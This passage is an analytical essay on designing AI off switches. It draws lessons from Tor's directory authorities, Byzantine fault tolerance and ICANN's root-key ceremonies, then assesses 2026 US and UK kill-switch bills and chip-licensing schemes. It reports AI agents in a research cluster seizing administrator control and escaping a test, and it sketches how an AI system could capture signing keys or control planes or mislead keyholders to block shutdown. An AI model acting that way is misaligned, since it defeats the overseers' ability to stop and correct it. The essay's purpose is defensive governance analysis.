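More than two million people use Tor each day, according to *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Tor hides which websites they visit by sending their traffic through three relays, which are computers run by volunteers. The first relay receives the user's address and the last receives the destination, but no relay receives both. Somebody who ran all three of a user's relays could link that user to the sites they visit, so users need a trustworthy list of relays. Servers called directory authorities write this list. They are Tor's control plane, and the thousands of relays are its data plane.

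At first, Tor users' software trusted any single directory authority. Tor Project's *Tor directory protocol, version 3* describes how one lying authority could give users a completely distorted view of the network, so adding authorities would have made Tor less secure. Web browsers had the same problem with their hundreds of certificate authorities. Tor now requires a majority of its authorities. In October 2026 it had nine voting authorities in six countries, according to NothingToHide's *Directory Authorities by Network Health* (2026), and a relay needed the support of five.

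The authorities write a new list every hour, which takes about ten minutes:

1. Each authority sends the others a signed vote, which lists the relays it knows about and their condition.
2. Each authority asks the others for any votes it is missing.
3. Each authority works out the result using the same rules, signs it and sends out its signature.
4. The authorities collect any missing signatures. The list is valid if at least five of them have signed it.

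Tor Project's *Computing a consensus from a set of votes* requires a listed relay to have the support of more than half of all authorities, not just of those that voted. Suppose an attacker controls three of the nine authorities and cuts off four honest ones. If only the five remaining votes counted, the attacker would have a majority and could add any relay. Under Tor's rule, a relay needs five votes, so the attacker is two short. The attacker could still keep every relay off the list, which would interrupt Tor but not take it over. An AI off switch should also set its approval threshold as a share of all keyholders, because an AI system that controlled part of the network might be able to delay some of their messages.

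The authorities also have to agree on numbers, such as how much traffic each relay can carry. Seven of the nine measured this in October 2026, and the list uses the median, or middle value. If three of the seven reported absurdly high speeds for a relay, the median would still be no higher than the highest honest measurement. If the list used the average, a single dishonest authority could change the result by almost any amount. Keyholders who monitor an AI cluster's electricity use with several meters could also take the median of the readings.

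The nine authorities run on nine different networks, but they all use Tor's own software, and eight run the same series of releases. A serious flaw in that software could expose most or all of them at once.

### The break-in of January 2010

In early January 2010 the Tor Project discovered that intruders had compromised two of the seven directory authorities and a server that held usage statistics. A valid list needed four signatures, so an intruder with two authorities had "only got two more to go", as Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, wrote in a follow-up message, Tor Project's *Re* (2010).

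Two false votes could not have added a relay to the list, nor could they have blocked the list, because the five honest authorities were enough to sign it. A system with seven members and a threshold of four can prevent both kinds of error with up to three members compromised.

Tor had also limited what an intruder could steal. Each authority uses a long-term identity key to approve a signing key for everyday use. The identity keys were probably safe because Tor did not store them on the affected machines. But the two authorities' signing keys were valid until April 12 and May 4, so an intruder who had copied them could have spent months trying to capture two more.

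The Tor Project therefore created new identity and signing keys for both authorities. It also replaced the two servers' relay keys, gave up their old network addresses, and reinstalled all three compromised servers. Users had to upgrade because Tor's software has a built-in list of the authorities to trust. Anyone who did not upgrade would continue to trust the old keys until they expired.

One of the compromised machines also hosted Tor's source code, which was potentially more dangerous than losing two votes. An attacker who could alter the code might have changed its list of trusted authorities or removed the check for four signatures. The Tor Project took the code offline, checked it and found no sign of tampering. Its main version-control system identifies each version by a hash that depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to old code would have been noticeable.

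Tor was also lucky. According to the Tor Project, the intruders apparently did not realise what they had broken into and used the servers to attack other targets. The incident is good evidence that Tor had a margin of safety, but not that it could have stopped an attacker trying to capture two more authorities.

### Agreement when some members lie

A dishonest keyholder can refuse to sign, but may do more harm by telling different people different things. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem using generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. If the messages are spoken, the loyal generals can guarantee agreement only if more than two-thirds of all generals are loyal.

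Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. If the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat, the first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying.

Signatures help, because the second lieutenant would have to produce a signed order to retreat. Lamport and colleagues found that with unforgeable written messages, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But this result assumes a general can tell when a message is missing, which requires a limit on how long delivery can take. On the internet, a missing message might be late, or an attacker might be blocking it.

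Without such a time limit, a group needs more than two-thirds of its members to be honest, even if it uses signatures. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov) gives the reasoning. Suppose a group has n members, of whom up to f are dishonest. The dishonest members might never reply, so the group must be able to act on n − f replies. But the f missing replies might be from honest members with slow connections, in which case all f dishonest members are among those who replied. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, which must outnumber the f dishonest ones. So n − 2f > f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1.

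With one traitor, the smallest such group has four members. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat are honest, Dan is a traitor, and three signatures are needed either to renew an AI system's licence or to stop it. If Ann, Bob and Dan sign a renewal, Cat and Dan cannot also issue a stop order, because they would need a third signature from Ann or Bob, and an honest member will not sign two contradictory orders. Any two groups of three share at least two members (3 + 3 − 4 = 2), and at least one of those two is honest.

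If Cat is removed and an order needs two signatures out of three, Ann and Dan could sign the renewal while Bob and Dan sign the stop order. The two groups share only Dan, so some machines might receive a valid order to run and others a valid order to stop.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington extend this to larger groups. With 3f + 1 members and quorums of 2f + 1, any two quorums share at least one honest member. The early methods for reaching this kind of agreement either relied on timely messages or were too slow for practical use, according to *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which introduced a faster method.

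Tor's majority vote follows a different model, which assumes that every message arrives within a fixed time, so that all the honest authorities work from the same votes. Overlap between majorities isn't enough, because two groups of five out of nine may share only one member, who could be dishonest. Luo and colleagues explain that nine authorities can in theory tolerate up to four dishonest members if the timing assumption holds, but only two if it doesn't.

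Even honest authorities can calculate different lists if a vote reaches only some of them. The Tor Project's *Outline* tells authorities to reject votes that others upload late, which makes such a split less likely but still possible.

This also affects the earlier three-of-five off switch, which can tolerate two compromised keyholders only if everyone agrees on who has approved what. Without timely messages, five keyholders can tolerate only one dishonest member, and four must approve. An off switch can avoid some of this difficulty if a valid stop order always overrides a renewal. A machine that received both orders would then stop, whichever came first, but the rule cannot help if a machine never receives the stop order.

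### Volunteers who guard the root key

DNS is the internet's address system. Its DNSSEC extension adds signatures that let resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, check that answers are genuine. The key for the DNS root authenticates the keys of .com, .nl and other top-level domains, which in turn authenticate the names below them. The root key is therefore the single root of trust for the whole system. Anyone with a copy could sign false answers for any name, although they would also need a way to get those answers to users.

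ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, keeps the root key at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven cryptographic officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, and at least three must take part before anyone can use the key. At what ICANN calls a ceremony, staff take a tamper-resistant device containing the key out of a safe, three officers activate it with smartcards, and the device signs a set of working keys. Staff then lock everything away again.

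According to *Root KSK Ceremonies* from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root key, ceremonies usually take place four times a year, and at each one the root key normally signs working keys to cover three months. Between ceremonies, the working keys sign the DNS root without the officers. The root key can therefore stay locked away, unlike DigiNotar's key, which was inconvenient to lock away because it had to sign something every few hours.

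The ceremony has many physical parts, and any of them can fail. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for a few days because of a faulty safe. Nobody lost service, because ceremonies take place well before the new working keys are needed. In 2026, for example, IANA scheduled each one at least seven weeks before the quarter it covered. If ICANN had not been able to fix the safe, it could have used the other site, but a different group of officers would have had to travel.

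The pandemic was a bigger problem because it affected both sites at once. If each of seven officers has an independent 20% chance of being unable to travel, fewer than three will be available only about once in 200 ceremonies. But the pandemic kept officers at home at the same time, another example of a common-cause failure. According to ICANN, officers temporarily could attend ceremonies only remotely. An officer on a video link can watch and object, but somebody in the room has to handle the smartcards. Continuing the ceremonies was reasonable, because letting the working keys expire would have disrupted DNS for many users, but it gave the staff in the room more of the power the quorum was supposed to divide.

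### A backup in seven parts

ICANN also needs a way to recover the root key if it loses both sites. Seven other volunteers hold shares that unlock an encrypted backup, and any five shares are enough. The backup uses secret sharing, the same method as in the earlier example of five friends with the secret number 6. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979.

A smaller example shows what happens when a shareholder leaves. Suppose the secret is 4, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer uses the formula p(x) = 4 + 5x, where 5 was chosen at random, and keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The shares p(1), p(2) and p(3) are 9, 3 and 8. The first two people can recover the secret by calculating 2×9 − 3 = 15 and taking the remainder after division by 11, which is 4.

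The third person leaves, perhaps keeping a copy of the share 8. If the dealer gives the same share to a replacement, the former member still needs only one other share to recover the secret. The dealer instead keeps the secret at 4 but picks a new random number, 3. The formula becomes p(x) = 4 + 3x, and the new shares are 7, 10 and 2. The first two people can still recover the secret, because 2×7 − 10 = 4. But if the former member combines the old 8 with the second person's new 10, the result is 3×10 − 2×8 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, not 4.

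Everyone must also destroy their old shares, because any two old shares would still reveal the secret. The method therefore protects against former members only if the remaining members follow the procedure.

In April 2024, IANA replaced two of the seven recovery shareholders and reissued the shareholders' cards. From November 2023 to November 2025, it also replaced five of the 14 officers. Keeping a quorum working takes regular maintenance like this. If ICANN didn't replace departing officers, it would eventually struggle to gather the three needed for a ceremony. Neglect had the opposite effect at Ronin, where a forgotten permission made withdrawals easier to approve.

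### Eight years between key changes

ICANN has changed the root key only twice. Every resolver that checks signatures must have the new public key before the old one goes out of use, or it will reject genuine answers. ICANN planned the first change for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because of confusing signals from the root servers (ICANN, *The Recent KSK Rollover*, 2018).

The second change took much longer. According to slides from NOG.FI, a group for Finnish network operators, preparations began in 2020, but the keyholders could not travel until 2022. ICANN generated a key in 2023, then abandoned it because the devices storing it were nearing the end of their life. It generated another in April 2024 and published it in January 2025.

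ICANN started using the new key on October 11, 2026, as planned, and announced four days later that the change was complete. It had received reports of problems on some systems and was still assessing whether the change was related to them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). In July, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had already accepted the new key. Branscombe (2026) had warned in *Key change* that people might notice the change if AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027.

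The new key went into use nearly two and a half years after ICANN generated it. ICANN had good reason to be careful, since a mistake could have cut many people off from much of the internet. But that delay would be unacceptable if someone stole the root key.

Part of the delay is deliberate. Resolvers that update automatically must observe a new key for 30 days before they trust it, which would give ICANN time to notice if an intruder published a false key. In an emergency, the same rule would delay a genuine replacement by a month. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* notes that software vendors often distribute new keys with their regular updates. This could be faster, but the vendors would then have to be trustworthy too.

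An AI company could use a much shorter waiting period for changes to its list of keyholders. At Drift, the attackers took the money in under 12 minutes. If new administrators had needed to wait a day before using their powers, the exchange might have had time to respond.

### Whether an emergency stop can wait

Quorums are better at preventing misuse than at guaranteeing a quick decision. Luo and colleagues find that an attacker could cheaply prevent Tor's directory authorities from agreeing on a new list without compromising any of them.

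Tor reduces the harm from such interruptions by letting users keep an old list, which in effect makes the list a licence to run with a day's grace. A list that becomes valid at 1:00 officially expires at 4:00, but the Tor Project's *Client operation* generally allows users' software to rely on it for up to another 24 hours if there is no newer one.

Old lists also delay the removal of a dangerous relay. Suppose the authorities discover at 1:05 that a relay is malicious. They can leave it off the 2:00 list at the earliest, and software that has the 1:00 list will fetch a new one at a random time between 2:45 and 3:50. Some users could keep using the malicious relay for nearly three hours, even if the authorities agree immediately.

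People are less predictable than servers. Suppose, for illustration, that five keyholders receive an urgent request to stop a model, and each has an independent 80% chance of answering within 30 minutes during the day and a 50% chance at night. The calculation assumes that everyone who answers agrees to stop the model.

| Approvals needed | Stopped within 30 minutes, day | Stopped within 30 minutes, night |
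|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 19% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 3% |

The three-of-five rule protected equally well against both errors when honest keyholders were always reachable, but here it fails to stop the model in time on half of all nights. Choosing keyholders in different time zones would help, because some would always be awake. But a request to stop a model that is breaking into other companies probably should not wait for three people to read it, even in daytime.

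If a model needed a licence to keep running, such delays would stop it instead. But a four-hour licence would need 2,190 renewals a year, and nobody could hold that many ceremonies. The keyholders would have to let programs renew the licence for them, and those programs could all make the same mistake.

An arrangement modeled on the root key may be more practical. The root key's officers meet four times a year to approve the working keys, which then sign changes to the DNS root, so the officers don't have to approve each change. An AI company's keyholders could meet every three months to sign a list of people who may each pause a model alone, and the permission would expire unless they renewed it. A saboteur who stole a listed person's credential could cause unnecessary pauses until it expired or somebody revoked it. An AI system that stole one could use it only to pause models, including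 itself.

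## Proposals for an AI off switch: laws and chips

An AI company that adopted this arrangement would still choose its own keyholders and would have commercial reasons to keep its models running. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed giving a government minister the power to order a shutdown. Some hardware researchers want to build the switch into the chips, so that a shutdown would not require the company's cooperation. None of these proposals was in force in early December 2026.

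### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. A copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the drafters probably wrote it without knowing about the incident.

The bill would cover any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

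Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
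- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take any of the actions it must be able to take. The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The fourth kind of incident is very broad, since a chatbot that flatters users to keep them talking might already qualify. However, any order must be proportionate to the incident.

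OpenAI reached the last known copy of its model ten days after the alert of July 19, so a company with fifteen days to report an incident could finish its whole response first. The Secretary would often have to hear about the incident from somebody else, such as the victim, to order a stop in time.

A bigger weakness is that the order goes to the company, which would carry it out with its own tools. If an AI system had captured the company's control plane and was blocking a shutdown, that would be a covered incident, but the Secretary would be ordering the company to do something it had already tried and failed to do. The bill provides for inspections, subpoenas and fines, but it does not give the Secretary direct power over the data centre where the model runs or the company that supplies its electricity.

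The fines are up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford the larger fine. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and might prefer to pay rather than comply. The fines also can't stop a system that its owner no longer controls.

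The bill also excuses a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a reporting form that fails to upload, but read literally, the exception would also cover an off switch that failed when somebody needed it, as long as the company repaired it in time. The bill does not explicitly require companies to practise a shutdown, so that failure might be the first sign of the defect.

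An attacker trying to force a shutdown could take over the company's shutdown tool, as intruders did with Stryker's device-management console, or forge an order from the department. The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. It does reduce the harm from a wrongful order by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights, so that the shutdown can be reversed. In writing its rules, the department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier model.

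A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company got an answer, unless the federal appeals court in Washington intervened sooner.

The bill may not have covered the July incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas this one began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion applied throughout. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model,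 was also involved. A better exclusion would end as soon as a system gets outside the limits of its test.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it does not pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, so he will have more influence over the party's agenda in January.

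### A British minister's power over data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power that would apply at a lower level, to individual buildings. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the campaign group worked with Sobel on the text, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated it on June 16, 2026, together with other proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill.

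The amendment *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations that let a secretary of state order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach of important computer systems, and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

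Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular emergency exercises. They would also have a secure channel for receiving orders, which should make a forged order harder to send. An operator could resume after a shutdown only once it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The American bill has no equivalent restart conditions.

The amendment also deals better with an order that nobody carries out. If an operator failed to comply, regulations could let officials close the premises and turn the systems off themselves. An operator can cut the power to a building without going through the AI company's control plane, so an AI system that had captured its own cluster would have difficulty stopping an engineer from opening a circuit breaker.

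But a large data centre may host banks and hospitals alongside an AI company, and cutting the power would shut down all their machines. The minister could instead order the shutdown of the AI system alone, but this would again depend on software that the system might have taken over. Somebody who gained control of the minister's secure channel could also try to shut down many data centres at once. The High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation, and the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, but both would happen only after the shutdown.

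The amendment has a gap similar to the American one. It covers AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not cover a model that a company is only testing internally.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026), Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, supported the powers but argued that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. Boost has an interest in selling British alternatives, but his point is sound. However carefully Britain designs its own switch, a customer whose AI runs on an American company's service can lose access if American authorities order the company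 to cut it off.

The government rejected the proposal within days. The Cabinet Office told Lloyd (2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system was still available elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch to contain a model that already has copies abroad, but a weaker one against having a switch at all, because the system causing the emergency might be running in a British data centre.

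Ministers had not ruled out all controls. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October the government proposed its own clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Inspections could help a minister decide when to stop a system, but would not give the minister a way to stop it.

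### Three more American bills

By December 4, Congress had three broader proposals to consider. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If the company never had to renew it, the approval would resemble a running licence only until release, and a model that became dangerous afterwards would keep running until somebody ordered it to stop. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

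The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It therefore comes closest to covering a case like July's. The evaluators might also notice a problem that the company's staff had dismissed, if they could see the same evidence and interpret it without relying on the company. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, the Secretary could order a halt but would have no inspectors to advise on when to do so.

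### A running licence in the chip

All these laws rely on an order reaching somebody who can carry it out. A chip that needs a renewed licence would stop working when the licence ran out, without any order. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) proposed such licences in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. One of their main aims was to enforce export controls, because a smuggled chip would be much less useful once its licence ran out.

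A simple version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a public key in a protected part of the chip.
2. A regulator, or the manufacturer acting for it, signs a licence that names the chip and allows it to run for a fixed time or perform a fixed amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the signature and starts counting.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new licence.

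According to the report, many chips already have some of the necessary parts, since phones and AI chips commonly check that their basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a software update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year. The main weakness is that someone with physical access and the right equipment might defeat the check, although doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be hard.

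In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposed a stronger design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block produces a fresh random number and checks for a signed licence that matches it, so an attacker cannot reuse an old licence. Disabling one block would achieve little, because the others would still be checking. The blocks protect against tampering with the chip, but if they all trust the same key, anyone who steals that key or takes control of the regulator that holds it can satisfy all of them.

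In an emergency, the length of the licence matters more than the number of blocks. An export regulator might be content with 30-day licences. If the renewal dates are spread evenly and the regulator stops renewing, only about 3% of the chips will stop within a day and 23% within a week. The agents in OpenAI's research cluster gained administrator control in an afternoon. To stop an AI system in time, licences would need renewing every few hours, which would make the renewal service critical to every licensed data centre.

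An AI system that captured the signing key could keep its own chips running. A saboteur who destroyed the key could stop everyone's chips, because licensed chips would lack the static stability of ordinary cloud machines, which keep running when their control plane fails. The issuer would at least need a protected backup of the key, as ICANN has for its own.

A chip also can't easily detect what it is being used for, so a licence that stops a dangerous model may stop a weather forecast on the same machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective design, in which a separate processor next to the AI chip checks whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. These might limit how many chips can work together on one training run. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both the chip and the processor.

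Under that design, any change to the rules could require signatures from several parties. If the United States and China both had to sign, neither could secretly add a rule that shut down the other's chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that risky training runs could require the consent of several parties, much as some nuclear weapons require codes from more than one person.

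Requiring signatures from both governments protects well against misuse by one of them but makes repairs slower. If engineers found a flaw that let an AI system escape the rules, the repair would need both signatures, and one country might delay its signature to gain something in another dispute. The governments could agree in advance that either may tighten a limit for a few days, but both must agree to loosen it.

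| Proposal | Who can order a stop | Who carries it out | What an AI system must capture to block it | If no order arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The AI company | The company's shutdown tools | The system keeps running |
| UK amendment | A secretary of state | The data-centre operator | The operator's controls, and officials may still cut the power | The system keeps running |
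| Chip licence from one issuer | The issuer, by not renewing | Each chip | The signing key or the chips' licence check | The chips stop when the licence expires |
| Chip rules under shared control | The agreed number of parties | A processor beside each chip | Enough parties' keys or the processor | The chips follow the existing rules |

### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, opposes built-in switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found security flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy a product with a government key inside. Reber accepted remote-wipe features on phones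 because the user controls them, but argued that a switch in the chip would be a flaw the owner could not remove.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers would hesitate to buy a chip that the US government could turn off. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and Chinese regulators had summoned the company days before the post to explain alleged backdoors in one of its chips. A licence would also make it harder to resell chips to buyers whom US law excludes. Such resale was still a concern in December 2026, when members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, as Hashim and colleagues report.

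Nvidia's objection deserves an answer whatever the company's motives. Aarne and colleagues had already argued that chip licensing does not need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. A manufacturer could publish the design, tell every buyer about it and let independent engineers test it. The chip would only need to check a licence, without giving the issuer access to the customer's data. Advocates can also point out that AI chips accept software updates signed by their manufacturer, so customers already depend on a key that someone could steal.

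This reply works well against the comparison with the Clipper Chip, which gave officials access to private messages, but less well against the worry that somebody will take control of the switch. Stryker's remote-wipe feature was no secret either, and intruders still used it against the company. An openly documented licence would have the same weakness if one stolen login could cancel it for everyone.

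The two sides could probably agree on a licensing system that limits any single order to a small share of the chips, gives owners notice before a routine expiry and divides the signing key among several organisations. These measures would make sabotage harder, but they would also slow an emergency stop, so they suit export control better than stopping an AI system that is attacking other companies.

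### Who should hold the switch

A single holder of the switch can act within minutes and cannot be outvoted. But that holder can be deceived, threatened or replaced, and may have private reasons to misuse the switch. For example, a company might leave a dangerous model running to avoid losing customers, or a government might shut down a model because journalists or political opponents depend on it.

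Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the worst version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone trying to seize power illegally has traditionally needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems do that work and obey one person, that person no longer needs their cooperation. The report identifies three main dangers, which are AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties built into them, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

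An off switch could make such a coup easier or harder. If a president's appointee could stop every AI system except the government's own, the president would have a large advantage over courts, newspapers and local governments that relied on those systems. But if nobody outside the chain of command could stop the government's systems, there might be no way to halt a coup that used them. If a system is under one chain of command, somebody outside that chain therefore needs to be able to stop it.

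By this standard, the AI Kill Switch Act offers limited protection. The Secretaries of Homeland Security and Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence all serve the same president, who can dismiss any of them. Even if the bill required all three to approve an order, they would form a much weaker quorum than three independent officials, for the same reason that Sky Mavis's five signatures at Ronin gave little protection. The outside checks are court review and a report to Congress, for which the bill sets no deadline. The British amendment is somewhat stronger because it requires a report to Parliament within seven days, which would make a politically motivated shutdown hard to hide.

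Having several independent holders reduces these dangers. A group of the company, a regulator and a court-appointed official would be difficult for one person to control. But its members might disagree about ambiguous evidence, and an AI system could exploit this by giving each of them a different explanation. They would also need time to decide, which an emergency at night might not allow.

### One to stop, several to restart

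Setting different thresholds for stopping and restarting eases the tradeoff between speed and protection. Suppose any one of five holders can pause an AI system, but at least three must approve a restart. The system would have to prevent all five from acting to avoid shutdown, and would have to win over three to start again after a pause. This would also reduce Forethought's worry about a single chain of command, since a leader would need to control every holder to keep an abusive system running.

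The drawback is more forced stops. Suppose each of the five holders makes a mistaken stop once every two years, and a real emergency happens once every ten years. Suppose also that each holder fails to respond in time in 20% of emergencies, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Mistaken stops | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.5 a year | 1 every 50 years |
| Any one of five holders | 2.5 a year | 1 every 31,000 years or so |

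The second figure for missed emergencies is too low, because real holders share phones, networks and sources of information. But even a much higher figure would leave most of the benefit. Each year, the five holders cause two extra mistaken stops and prevent about 0.02 missed emergencies, so the arrangement is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than 100 times as bad as a mistaken stop.

A developer testing a model's hacking skills should readily accept that trade, since it would lose 15 hours of work a year if each mistaken stop lasts six hours. A service that dispatches ambulances should not accept it unless it has a fallback, such as an older model or trained staff who can take over within seconds. The fallback makes each forced stop less disruptive, so it becomes reasonable to let more people stop the newer model.

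A malicious holder could also pause the system again after every restart. One remedy is to suspend a holder's power after a disputed stop until the other holders review the stop, but an AI system could exploit that rule by provoking false alarms so that holders lose their power one by one. The company would therefore have to appoint a temporary replacement before suspending anyone.

Under this arrangement, rivals are a poor choice to hold the power to pause AI systems. If any of five competing AI companies could pause all the others, one of them would soon be tempted to do so before a competitor's product launch, and governments would face a similar temptation. Both would have less reason to abuse the power if using it also paused their own systems, although a country behind in AI might still gain from stopping everyone. It is safer to give the power over each system to people who gain little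 from stopping it, and to let rivals raise an alarm instead.

### When there is no single place to switch off

Shutdown is most practical when an AI system needs a lot of computing power concentrated in one place. The largest models train on huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Sastry and colleagues point out that this computing power is easier to detect, measure and withhold than data or algorithms, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A regulator can visit these buildings, and an operator can cut their power.

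Decentralised training weakens that advantage. In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), on computers spread over three continents. The software let computers join and leave during training, so the run could continue if a machine broke down or a site was closed. INTELLECT-1 was much smaller than the largest models of its time, and slow connections between distant sites still make training less efficient. If that loss of efficiency shrinks, a switch in any one country will be less effective.

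Downloadable weights are a more immediate problem. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once thousands of people have a copy, the developer can shut down its own service but not their copies. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights might not be covered. The bill requires the department to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but new definitions would not retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

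Chip licences would affect these copies if the chips running them needed licences, but they would be much better at preventing large training runs than at stopping small copies. Suppose 5% of the world's AI chips are too old to have the licensing mechanism. A developer who needs 100,000 chips in one place would struggle to gather that many older chips unnoticed, but somebody who needs eight to run a downloaded model would not. The older chips would take several years to wear out, which is another reason a hardware switch would not help much in the near future.

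Delegation is a different problem, because stopping an agent may not stop the work it has handed to others. An agent might rent a server, give instructions to another company's agent and pay a person to finish a task. If a minister ordered the first agent's company to shut down its model, the order would stop none of these. Even a perfect chip licence would stop only the chips it covered, and the other company's agent would keep running under its own valid licence.

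Developers can limit how much delegated work continues after an agent is shut down by giving that work its own running licence. If the agent's credentials, rented servers and instructions to other agents all expired after an hour unless the original agent's owner renewed them, most of the work would end soon after the agent did. Companies would need to cooperate, since each service would have to recognise and enforce the expiry. Money already spent would not be recovered, and a person doing delegated work could carry on.
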